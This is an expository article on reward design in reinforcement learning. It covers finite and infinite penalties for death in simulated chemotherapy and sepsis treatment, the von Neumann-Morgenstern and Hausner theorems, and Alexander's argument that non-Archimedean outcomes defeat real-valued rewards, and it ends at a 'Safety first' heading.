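# Preference-based reinforcement learning and non-Archimedean rewards

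## Rewards, orderings and the Archimedean property

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The designer assigns a reward to what happens after each action, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a large total reward. The rules of a game supply these numbers, but in many other settings someone has to choose them, and for some goals it is hard to see what the right numbers would be. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead trains agents on comparisons between behaviours. Non-Archimedean rewards still place outcomes on a scale of value, but some differences on that scale are so large that no number of smaller ones adds up to them.

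Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, simulated chemotherapy for 1,000 patients, who each received a monthly dose for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the risk of death grows with both tumour size and toxicity. Their reward had separate parts for the tumour, the patient's wellness and survival, with −60 for a death and +15 for a cure. They chose a high penalty for death because overall survival is the main endpoint of most phase III trials. This justifies a large penalty, but hardly the specific value of 60, which Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, called "a rather arbitrary number". They also noted that the full reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, which by Zhao and colleagues' own account strongly influenced the results.

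*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour et al., 2017) gives the example of a medical treatment policy that should avoid the patient's death above all else, which suggests giving death a reward of minus infinity. Standard algorithms cannot handle infinite rewards, so designers use a finite value instead, but it is unclear what that value should be.

Medical papers differ widely in how they weigh death in the reward. *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018), which simulates sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives −250 for death and +250 for health, and subtracts 1 for each unit of drug. If one ignores discounting and the reward for interim progress, saving one unit of drug adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. *medDreamer* (2025) leaves the corresponding constant for clinicians to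 set. *medR* (2026) excludes mortality from the reward and uses it afterwards to judge whether a reward function produces good policies. Its main argument is that mortality is a noisy measure of treatment quality, because in intensive care a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best.

### States, policies and returns

To see what the number does, one needs the standard vocabulary. A state describes the situation at one moment (here, tumour size and toxicity), and an action is what the agent can do in it (here, the dose). Each action leads to a next state with certain probabilities and earns a reward $r(s,a)$, a real number. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. One run of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

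$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1 because they wanted the later months to count in full.

Chance affects what happens, so a single policy can produce many trajectories. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from there. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

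$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In words, the best value now is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state the action leads to. One can use the equation to solve the last step first and work backwards, as Zhao and colleagues did when they estimated their policy from the sixth month to the first.

Two months are enough for an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor chooses a high or a low dose in each month. A high first dose costs 2 in reward for its side effects, a low one costs nothing, and nobody dies in the first month. The second month ends in cure (+15), death (−60) or neither (0), with these chances:

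| First dose | Second dose | Cure | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 60% | 10% |
| High | Low | 30% | 2% |
| Low | High | 20% | 5% |
| Low | Low | 0% | 1% |

In the second month, after a high first dose, another high dose is worth $0.6 \times 15 - 0.1 \times 60 = 3$ and a low dose is worth $0.3 \times 15 - 0.02 \times 60 = 3.3$, so the low dose is better and the value of that state is 3.3. After a low first dose, the same calculation gives 0 for a high dose and −0.6 for a low one, so the value is 0. In the first month, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the high dose is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times 3.3 = 0.97$ and the low dose is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, so the optimal policy is a high dose followed by a low one.

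With everything else held fixed, the optimal policy depends on the penalty for death, which nobody knows how to set. If the penalty is below 56.25, the policy gives high doses in both months, which cures 60% of patients and kills 10%. Between 56.25 and about 228, it gives a high dose and then a low one. Above that, it gives low doses in both months, and 1% of patients die while none recover.

Giving death a reward of minus infinity does not rank the actions either. Every row of the table has some chance of death, so every action has a value of minus infinity, and the maximum in the Bellman equation cannot distinguish between them. The cancer simulation also always has some chance of death. In the version that Fürnkranz and colleagues ran, the monthly death rate is $e^{-4 + \text{tumour} + \text{toxicity}}$, so the chance of death is about 1.8% a month even when tumour size and toxicity are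 both zero.

### Which is better, and by how much

Ordinal information specifies which of two things is better, and cardinal information also specifies by how much. In football, a goal is better than a corner and a corner is better than a throw-in, but Fürnkranz and colleagues remark that it is difficult to turn those differences into real numbers. They also give the example of chess commentary, where annotators have one symbol for "White is better" and another for "White has the upper hand". Players know how the two rank, but neither symbol stands for a particular percentage of games won.

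If an agent could choose its outcomes directly, it would only need to know their order. But a policy leads to a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes, so the sizes of the rewards matter too. If a throw-in has a reward of 1, a corner 4 and a goal 6, a tactic that always wins a corner is better than one that produces a goal half the time and a throw-in the other half, which has an expected reward of 3.5. Squaring the rewards gives 1, 16 and 36. The outcomes stay in the same order, but the gamble now has an expected reward of 18.5 against 16 for the corner, so the agent switches tactics. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the agent's choice. For example, tripling the original rewards and adding 2 gives 5, 14 and 20, and the corner is still better, by 14 to 12.5.

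So a list of sure outcomes from best to worst does not determine what an agent should do under uncertainty. A ranking of gambles carries much more. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how to express "by how much" without writing down a single score. Suppose that A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. With a numerical utility $u$ this would read $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$. Move the negative terms across and halve both sides:

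$$\tfrac12 u(A) + \tfrac12 u(D) = \tfrac12 u(B) + \tfrac12 u(C)$$

This is the same as indifference between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. Somebody who can compare all such coin tosses has already given the amounts.

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that qualitative feedback is more natural than numbers and easier to acquire. However, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes explicit preference annotations as costly and hard to obtain at scale in clinical settings.

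### The Archimedean property

Real numbers also have the Archimedean property, which means that for any two positive real numbers, enough copies of the smaller one add up to more than the larger. For example, a billion and one copies of 0.001 add up to more than a million. The property is easy to overlook because all everyday quantities share it.

A scale without the Archimedean property can rate each treatment with a pair of numbers, the first for survival and the second for comfort. Pairs are added entry by entry and compared in lexicographic order, so the pair with the larger first entry ranks higher and the second entry only breaks ties. One unit of comfort is $(0,1)$ and one unit of survival is $(1,0)$. Adding $n$ units of comfort gives $(0,n)$, which ranks below $(1,0)$ however large $n$ is, so the scale is non-Archimedean. Samuel Alexander's argument that some tasks have no faithful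 real-valued reward starts from the mismatch between such scales and the real numbers, which are Archimedean.

If the penalty for death is finite, a lesser harm can always outweigh either death itself or some risk of it. Suppose the penalty is 60 for death and 1 for each month of a side effect. Without discounting, 61 months of the side effect outweigh a death. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, even an endless run of side effects has a total penalty of only 10, so it never outweighs a certain death. But a 1% risk of death has an expected penalty of 0.6, which is less than the penalty for a single month of the side effect, so an agent that maximises expected return will take that risk to spare the patient the month.

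### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms under which preferences over lotteries can be represented by real numbers.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Ties are fine, but "I cannot compare these" is not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
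- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then it stays so after one mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and the reverse holds too. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", whatever the weight of the coin.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

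Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued utility function such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, which is why linearly rescaling the football scores was harmless but squaring them was not.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that is exactly as good as that outcome. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists. One can also run the construction in reverse to find out what a given reward function commits its designer to. With rewards of +15 for cure, −60 for death and 0 for living on uncured, and leaving aside the terms for tumour size and wellness, living on uncured is exactly as good as a gamble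 with an 80% chance of cure and a 20% chance of death, because $0.8 \times 15 = 0.2 \times 60$. A doctor or a patient could dispute the trade-off when it is stated this way.

The theorem gives a utility to each whole trajectory, and reinforcement learning wants a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues supply the missing condition in their study of the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals. Their fifth axiom concerns what happens when the same first step $t$ comes before either of two possible futures: it must shrink the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, or leave it unchanged. Given all five axioms, and only then, the utility of a trajectory that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$ takes the form

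$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which has the same shape as the Bellman equation. The step rewards are unique only up to a positive factor. Adding a constant to each of them is no longer harmless, as longer trajectories would collect it more often.

Of the first four axioms, the rule "avoid death at any cost" breaks continuity. Let A be a cure, B survival without a cure, and C death, and consider a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. At $p = 1$ the gamble is a certain cure, which is better than B. At any lower $p$, even 0.999999, it carries some risk of death, so it is worse than B. No value of $p$ makes the gamble exactly as good as B, so the construction cannot assign B a number. Continuity is in effect the Archimedean property applied to lotteries, where one makes the large loss improbable instead of adding up small ones.

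The other three axioms can still hold. Suppose the doctor first minimises the probability of death and then, among policies that tie, maximises an ordinary expected reward. This rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. Giving death a reward of $-\infty$ is cruder and also violates independence. A cure is better than no cure, but if each is mixed with a 50% chance of death, both mixtures are worth $-\infty$ and the preference disappears. It also makes a 1% risk of death no better than a 50% risk, though someone who wants to avoid death "at any cost" would surely prefer the smaller risk.

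Some goals fail more than one axiom. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare medical treatments by survival first. If the patient survives under both treatments, one counts as at least as good as the other only if it is no worse on both toxicity and tumour size. Completeness fails because two treatments can be incomparable, for instance when one leaves a smaller tumour and the other causes less toxicity. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises one expected reward under the hard constraint that the expected total of another stays at or above zero. If a lottery is exactly at the limit, mixing in any chance of a forbidden outcome breaks the constraint, so continuity fails. Independence also fails in their example.

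A doctor may not really want continuity to fail. Under strict priority for survival, the doctor must choose the last row of the dosing table, where nobody recovers, over a row in which 30% recover but one more patient per hundred dies. This is partly because of the two-month horizon, which leaves out deaths that an untreated tumour may cause later. But strict priority would also rule out a near-certain cure that caused one extra death in a billion. Perhaps "at any cost" often means a very large sacrifice rather than an unlimited one, in which case a large finite penalty is the right model and the only difficulty is finding it. If the priority is meant literally, no finite penalty can express it for every possible gamble.

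Researchers have tried three replacements for the single real-valued reward. Ranked rewards use several real numbers listed in order of priority, much as in Melvin Hausner's 1953 theorem, which does not assume continuity. With comparisons, a judge says only which of two behaviours is better, although the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic formula, can convert the answers into real-valued scores. With good-enough labels, the judge says whether an outcome meets a standard, but does not rank the outcomes that pass or the outcomes that fail.

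## The argument that some tasks have no faithful real-valued reward

In the dosing example, a finite penalty for death fails because every policy leads to a lottery, and a small enough risk of death is always worth taking. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real-valued rewards can fail even when chance plays no part. Some tasks, he claims, have infinitely many possible outcomes with large differences between them, and no assignment of real numbers can reflect all of these differences. He concludes that "traditional" reinforcement learning, his term for learning from real-valued rewards, will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as humans in every area. His theorem is correct but much too weak to support this conclusion.

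### Significant differences

The ordinary Archimedean property relies on addition, but people rank many things they cannot add. For example, it is unclear what it would mean to add the beauty of one song to that of another. Alexander therefore restates the property with a single relation, "significantly less than", written $\ll$. For real numbers, he fixes a margin $r > 0$ and counts $x$ as significantly less than $y$ if $x \le y - r$. With a margin of 1, the number 3 is significantly less than 4 but not significantly less than 3.5.

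The real numbers then have what he calls the generalised Archimedean property. If each number in an infinite sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ is significantly less than the next, then for every real number $y$, some $x_i$ is significantly greater than $y$. This holds because each step adds at least $r$, so $x_i \ge x_0 + ir$, which eventually exceeds $y + r$.

This version no longer uses addition, so it applies to any collection with a relation $\ll$. Alexander calls such a collection Archimedean if, for every infinite chain $x_0 \ll x_1 \ll x_2 \ll \dots$ and every member $y$, some $x_i$ is significantly above $y$. It is non-Archimedean if some chain has no element significantly above some $y$. In all his examples, $y$ is significantly above every element of the chain.

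A real-valued function $f$ accurately measures the collection if there is one margin $r > 0$ such that, for all members $a$ and $b$,

$$a \ll b \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(a) \le f(b) - r$$

So two elements differ significantly exactly when their values under the function differ by at least $r$. The theorem is that no real-valued function accurately measures a non-Archimedean collection. Suppose some $f$ did, and take a chain that never gets significantly above $y$. Each step along the chain raises $f$ by at least $r$, so some $f(x_i)$ is at least $f(y) + r$. By the definition of accurate measurement, $y \ll x_i$, which contradicts the choice of $y$.

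For example, if the margin is 1, $x_0$ scores 0 and $y$ scores 1,000, then $x_{1001}$ must score at least 1,001, which puts it significantly above $y$. A margin of 0.001 only postpones the contradiction to step 1,000,001.

Alexander's contribution is to apply existing mathematics to rewards. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce brought semiorders into economics to describe preferences in which small differences go unnoticed. Somebody may not taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but will taste several hundred. A Scott-Suppes representation gives each option a number so that one option is better than another exactly when its number is more than 1 higher. This is Alexander's accurate measurement with the scores divided by $r$, except for how it treats a gap that exactly equals the margin. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, describe as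 well known that no such representation exists if an infinite rising chain has something above it or an infinite falling chain has something below it. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, restates the full result that, for what the paper calls typical semiorders, the representation exists if and only if there is no such chain and a separability condition holds.

### Proved and speculative examples

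The theorem matters for reinforcement learning only if some tasks have non-Archimedean outcomes. Alexander separates examples he can prove from ones that are merely plausible, and the more familiar examples are all in the second group.

| What is ranked | Infinite chain | Beyond the whole chain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of sets | Sets with 1, 2, 3, … members | The set of all whole numbers | Proved |
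| Running times | Algorithms that take about $n$, $n^2$, $n^3$, … steps | An algorithm that takes about $2^n$ steps | Proved |
| Strength of mathematical theories | Theories that each prove the last one consistent | A theory that proves all of them consistent together | Proved |
| Musical beauty | Songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last | A song significantly more beautiful than all of them | Speculative |
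| Surgical harm | Bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last | Killing the patient | Assumed for illustration |

In the surgical example, a robotic surgeon could carry out any of an infinite list of bad procedures. Each is significantly worse than the one before, but all are significantly better than killing the patient. No real-valued penalties can keep a fixed margin between all of these outcomes. Read literally, Alexander's definition does not cover this case, because it concerns chains of outcomes that get better and this one gets worse. But the proof still works if we reverse the order and change the sign of the scores. The bigger difficulty is that nobody has shown that surgery contains such an infinite list. A surgeon might well distinguish only five or fifty grades of harm short of death, and scores from 0 to −50, with −51 for death, would keep a margin of 1 between successive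 grades, including death.

The musical example works only if beauty is objective and has the right structure. Alexander claims only that this is plausible. He also cites John Stuart Mill, who held that people who know two pleasures well may refuse to give up one of them for any quantity of the other. Intelligence is a third speculative example. If there is an endless series of AGIs, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another that is significantly more intelligent than them all, then no real-valued measure of machine intelligence is accurate. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, leave that question open. They study a real-valued measure that averages an agent's rewards over many environments, and ask only whether it should allow negative values.

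Alexander says that he used music and surgery to make the argument intuitive, and that sceptical readers can use a mathematical example instead. A mathematical theory is a set of axioms, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. He starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and calls it $x_0$. Adding the axiom "$x_0$ is consistent" gives a stronger theory $x_1$, adding "$x_1$ is consistent" gives $x_2$, and so on. The theory $y$ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that all the $x_i$ taken together are consistent. One theory counts as significantly weaker than another if the second proves that the first is consistent, so every $x_i$ is significantly weaker than both $x_{i+1}$ and $y$.

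The corresponding task is to type up a theory. The agent gets applause according to the theory's strength, or tomatoes if the theory is inconsistent. Judging strength is not computable in general, so Alexander offers a version that also requires the agent to prove the theory consistent from the usual axioms of set theory. The chain above still works under this restriction. A checker could verify the proof mechanically, but it would still have to determine the theory's strength.

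Alexander admits that this task is contrived, but replies that the standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem also relies on contrived programs. The comparison is fair as long as the claim is about all tasks, because one contrived task is enough to show that real-valued rewards cannot keep a fixed margin in every case.

### The two buttons

Alexander uses an environment with two buttons to answer the objection that a very large finite reward could replace an infinite one. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of two (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing on the others. The waits between blue rewards keep doubling, but an infinite reward is worth any finite wait, so the agent should keep pressing blue.

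Now suppose the designer replaces the infinite amount with 1,000,000. After the blue payment on press $2^j$, the next one is another $2^j$ presses away, and the agent could earn $2^j$ from the red button in that time. Waiting still makes sense after press $2^{19}$, because the agent gives up 524,288 to get 1,000,000. After press $2^{20}$, it would give up 1,048,576 for the same payment, and all later waits are longer. An agent that understands the rules therefore collects 21 blue payments and then presses red forever. If the payment is a billion, the agent switches after press $2^{30}$ instead.

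This calculation leaves out discounting, which makes the agent switch much earlier. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless run of red presses is worth 100. A reward of 1,000,000 that is 1,024 presses away is worth only about 34, so the agent stops pressing blue after press 1,024. An infinite reward would still be infinite after discounting.

The problem in this example comes from adding payments over time. The totals from one press of red, two presses, three presses and so on keep rising, but a single blue payment is larger than any of them. This is the same problem as the months of side effects that eventually outweigh a death. The example does not depend on the theorem about accurate measurement, because there are only three possible payments (nothing, 1 and the infinite amount), and the scores 0, 1 and 2 would keep a margin of 1 between them.

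Some real-valued rewards produce the right behaviour here. Alexander considers paying $1{,}000{,}000 \times 2^j$ on blue press $2^j$, so that the payments grow as fast as the waits. He objects that the designer would be writing the correct actions into the reward, which is possible only because the environment is so simple. An even simpler reward gives 0 for every red press and 1 for every blue payment, so the agent never gains by pressing red, whatever the discount factor. This reward has the same weakness, because it works only if the designer knows that red will never matter. If the blue button broke, the agent would have no reason to press red, although each red press is supposed to be worth something. The example is a good argument against picking one large number without knowing how long the agent may have to wait, but it does not show that every real-valued reward leads to the wrong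 policy.

### Keeping the order without the margin

Accurate measurement requires the same margin everywhere. Without that requirement, real numbers can rank the chain and its upper bound. For example, if $x_i$ scores $1 - 2^{-i}$ and $y$ scores 1, the chain scores 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, always rising but staying below 1. With these scores, an agent that can choose its outcome directly will always choose the best one available.

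A faithful real-valued reward also exists whenever all the outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. A song is a finite sequence of key presses and a typed theory is a finite sequence of symbols, so one can list all the songs or all the theories. Each outcome's reward is the sum of $2^{-k}$ over all outcomes $k$ that rank below it. If $b$ is better than $a$, then $a$ and everything below it rank below $b$, so $b$ has the higher reward. Some real-valued reward is therefore always higher for a stronger theory, even in the example for which Alexander gives a proof, although this construction gives no practical way to compute it.

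If length is also limited, there are only finitely many songs. Given a complete ranking of them, the scores 0, 1, 2 and so on keep a margin of 1 after all. But the rewards must then cover a wide range, since a chain of a million songs needs a range nearly a million times the margin.

When an infinite chain of increasing scores stays below a fixed score, the gaps between successive scores have to shrink. With the scores $1 - 2^{-i}$, the gap between $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ is $2^{-(i+1)}$. Small gaps are not a problem if a program computes the reward exactly and the computer stores enough digits. If the scores are noisy, as human ratings are, the agent needs more and more of them to tell which option is better as the gaps shrink. Alexander similarly observes that scores which respect the order must level off, so even tiny measurement errors would eventually exceed the differences.

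The size of the problem depends on how the designer spaces the scores. Suppose each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and we want the gap between two options to be twice the standard error of the difference between their average ratings. With $n$ ratings per option, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, so we need $n = 8/\text{gap}^2$. The table compares the scores above with the scores $1 - 1/(i+1)$, which also rise towards 1 but more slowly.

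| Step $i$ | Gap with $1 - 2^{-i}$ | Ratings per option | Gap with $1 - 1/(i+1)$ | Ratings per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 32 | 1/2 | 32 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 32,768 | 1/42 | 14,112 |
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 33,554,432 | 1/132 | 139,392 |
| 20 | 1/2,097,152 | about 35 trillion | 1/462 | 1,707,552 |

The number of ratings needed grows as $4^i$ when the gaps between scores halve, but only roughly as $i^4$ when they shrink more slowly. The exponential growth therefore comes from choosing scores with halving gaps, not from the theorem. Some growth is unavoidable, though, because infinitely many gaps that fit below a fixed score must shrink towards zero.

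Shrinking gaps also distort choices between gambles, even without noise. In the surgical example, let the mildest procedure score 0, let procedure $i$ score $-(1 - 2^{-i})$, and let death score −1. These scores rank all the sure outcomes correctly. Procedure 10 scores about −0.99902, while a gamble with a 99.9% chance of death and a 0.1% chance of the mildest procedure scores −0.999, which is slightly higher. An agent that maximises expected reward would therefore choose this gamble over procedure 10, even though the patient survives procedure 10. This seems to me a more serious problem than the need for extra ratings, because more data would not remove it.

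A later paper, *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021), also relies on the distinction between order and margin, but for a different question. It asks whether one can convert agents built for one formal version of reinforcement learning to another while preserving which agent does better. Alexander and Pedersen compare four versions, in which agents and environments may each be deterministic or random, and find that no two are equivalent in this sense. To prove that some conversions are impossible, they mix two environments in different proportions to obtain an infinite series of rising values with another value above them all. The conversion would have to turn all these values into whole numbers, since the paper uses whole-number rewards and the converted setting is deterministic. But an infinite rising series of whole numbers cannot stay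 below another whole number, because each step adds at least 1. Fractions can rise forever below a limit, so this step of the proof fails for them, and Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether their result holds with fractional rewards.

### Debreu's counterexample

Some orderings cannot be represented by real numbers, even when no margin is required. The standard example, which the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1954, is the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. The survival and comfort example uses this order, since comfort only breaks ties.

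Suppose a real-valued function $u$ preserved this order. For every real number $a$, the pair $(a,1)$ ranks above $(a,0)$, so there is a gap between $u(a,0)$ and $u(a,1)$. Every gap between two real numbers contains a fraction, so choose one for each $a$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, then $(b,0)$ ranks above $(a,1)$, so the whole gap for $b$ is above the gap for $a$. The gaps therefore do not overlap, and each $a$ has a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, since one can put all the fractions in a numbered list but not all the real numbers. So no such $u$ exists.

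Thus the real line can contain Alexander's chain, but not uncountably many separate gaps. Debreu's result rules out more, but it needs a first entry that can be any real number. If a hospital records survival as a whole percentage and comfort on a scale from 0 to 10, then eleven times the survival figure plus the comfort figure preserves the lexicographic order. This works for a single assessment at the end of treatment, but if the agent adds up monthly scores, enough comfort can again outweigh survival.

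### Whether the argument bars the way to general intelligence

To reach his conclusion, Alexander also assumes that an AGI should have no trouble understanding and at least attempting a task with non-Archimedean rewards. Real numbers cannot accurately represent the value of actions in such a task, so he infers that real-valued rewards will probably not lead to an AGI. He suggests learning from comparisons instead, or using rewards from larger number systems such as Laurent series, hyperreal numbers or surreal numbers.

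The premise is reasonable, but the inference wrongly assumes that the rewards in training must have the same structure as the values in every task that the trained system can attempt. Suppose that an agent gets 1 for a correct proof that one mathematical theory is stronger than another, and 0 for anything else. An agent that became good at this would know a lot about a non-Archimedean ordering, and one could then ask it to type up the strongest theory it can find. It would be attempting Alexander's task after training on only two different rewards. Natural selection is a looser example, since it works through whole numbers of surviving offspring but produced people who study infinite sets.

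Any actual training run also contains only finitely many rewards. If an agent composes a million songs, a judge can rank them and score them from 1 to a million, whether or not musical beauty is Archimedean. Alexander could reply that a designer must fix the reward function before knowing which songs the agent will write, and that the scores will mislead the agent somewhere along the chain. That may well be true, and it matters if the agent must pursue exactly the right goal, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal can still be highly intelligent.

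Much of the wider debate concerns two claims that are easy to confuse. The reward hypothesis is about goals. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the two claims and address only the reward hypothesis. Alexander's theorem is relevant to the reward hypothesis because it concerns what rewards can express, but his conclusion about AGI concerns how abilities arise.

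Alexander and Pedersen criticize Silver and colleagues for not making clear which numbers rewards may be, and say that *Reward is Enough* conspicuously does not rule out non-Archimedean rewards. If they are right, the 2020 argument is an objection only to a version of the hypothesis that requires real-valued rewards.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also respond to Silver and colleagues, but they object to the use of a single number. The usual argument for a vector of rewards is that a single reward is a vector with one entry, whereas combining several entries into one number loses information. This argument does not depend on infinite chains, since a designer may want to keep cost and safety separate even if a finite amount of one can always make up for the other.

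*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a more modest conclusion. It accepts that the reward hypothesis has helped to produce many of the field's best-known results, but points out that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable options. It asks researchers to recognise these limits and be open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives a mathematical condition under which preferences in a sequential decision problem need a two-dimensional reward. Neither argument depends on whether real-valued rewards can lead to AGI.

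Since Alexander wrote, AI systems have become much better at mathematical proof. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A system at this level could very likely at least attempt to write down a strong theory and prove it consistent. Whether this counts against Alexander depends on how the system was trained. If it learned from mathematical texts as well as from rewards, for instance, it could have picked up the idea of an infinite ordering from the texts, and its success would be little evidence of what real-valued rewards can achieve alone.

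## Rewards with infinite parts and rewards ranked by priority

One of Alexander's two alternatives to real-valued rewards is to use a larger number system. This keeps most of reinforcement learning intact, because the agent still adds up rewards and maximises their expected sum. Which numbers are needed depends on which assumption behind real-valued rewards one gives up.

Bowling and colleagues showed that preferences fit Sutton's reward hypothesis exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom of their own, temporal γ-indifference. In their theorem, the outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

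When $\gamma(t) = 1$, a step leaves the difference between two possible futures unchanged. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone goes to a concert or to the dentist, with an hour's wait before one of the two. The fifth axiom requires the person to be indifferent about which one has the wait. For smaller values of $\gamma(t)$, it requires the same indifference with a biased coin.

If the axioms hold and the empty history has utility 0, the reward for a step is the utility of the history that consists of that step alone. Because the discount factor can depend on the step, one theorem covers several common settings. A factor of 1 throughout gives the total or average reward, a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode.

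### Short memory and real numbers

A Markov reward must be a real number and depend only on the latest step, two restrictions that are easy to confuse. The first four axioms are enough for a real-valued reward if it may depend on the whole history. After history $h$, the reward for step $t$ is the change in utility that the step brings, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. The fifth axiom removes the reward's dependence on earlier steps, while continuity makes the utilities real numbers.

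David Abel and colleagues studied the first limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). One of their examples, which Bowling and colleagues retell, has two states with the same two actions, and the designer accepts exactly the policies that choose a different action in each state. Suppose the agent passes through each state once and can go left or right in each. The returns of left-left and right-right have the same sum as those of left-right and right-left, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So if left-right and right-left share the highest return, the two unacceptable policies must have it too.

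Adding memory solves this problem. If the second state also records the first action, a reward of 1 for changing direction makes exactly the right policies optimal. Memory does not help with "avoid death at any cost", which needs rewards that are not real numbers. With real-valued rewards, a small enough risk of death is still worth taking, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

### Hausner's theorem

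In a 1953 report and a 1954 book chapter, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom. He showed that if preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, expected utility can still represent them, but the utilities are vectors whose expected values are compared in lexicographic order.

Vector utilities can be changed in more ways than real-valued ones without altering the preferences they represent. Besides changing zero points and units, one may add any multiple of a higher-priority component to a lower-priority one. Suppose two treatments have survival and comfort scores of $(0.9, 5)$ and $(0.9, 7)$. Adding 100 times the survival score to the comfort score gives $(0.9, 95)$ and $(0.9, 97)$, and the second treatment is still preferred. If the survival scores differ, the comfort scores do not matter. The preferences therefore do not determine how much comfort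 a unit of survival is worth, a number that a designer using a single real-valued reward has to invent.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* states the theorem with a finite number $d$ of entries for any set of outcomes, which is too strong. A finite number is enough for finitely many outcomes, since $n$ outcomes never need more than $n - 1$ priorities, but infinitely many outcomes can need infinitely many priorities. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* therefore treats the finite-dimensional case separately. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) constructs, for any ordered set, preferences whose priority levels have the same order.

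The paper's extension to sequences of events has the same problem, even with a single kind of event. If the event is one more day of life, a history is a number of days. A doctor first minimises the probability that the patient lives zero further days, then breaks ties by the probability of exactly one day, then of exactly two, and so on. This ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. It also satisfies the paper's axiom of memorylessness, under which a past event does not change the ranking of possible futures, because one extra day at the start moves every probability down by one place. Each level outranks all the later ones together, and a vector with $d$ entries can represent only $d$ levels.

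If the discount factor is constant and there is a finite number $k$ of kinds of event, at most $k$ priorities are needed, because every history's utility is a discounted sum of the same $k$ reward vectors. For the general case, *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) describes vectors with one entry for each member of an ordered set of priorities. Within each vector, any nonempty set of nonzero entries must have a first member, which guarantees that any two different vectors have a first entry where they differ.

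McCarthy and colleagues also give up completeness. In their example, a person values both fame and love infinitely more than money but can only roughly compare fame with love. A set of lexicographic orderings can represent such preferences, with one option at least as good as another only if it ranks at least as high in every ordering. The medical rule of Fürnkranz and colleagues, which puts survival first and then leaves toxicity and tumour size incomparable, can be represented by two orderings, one by survival and then toxicity, and the other by survival and then tumour size.

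### Safety first

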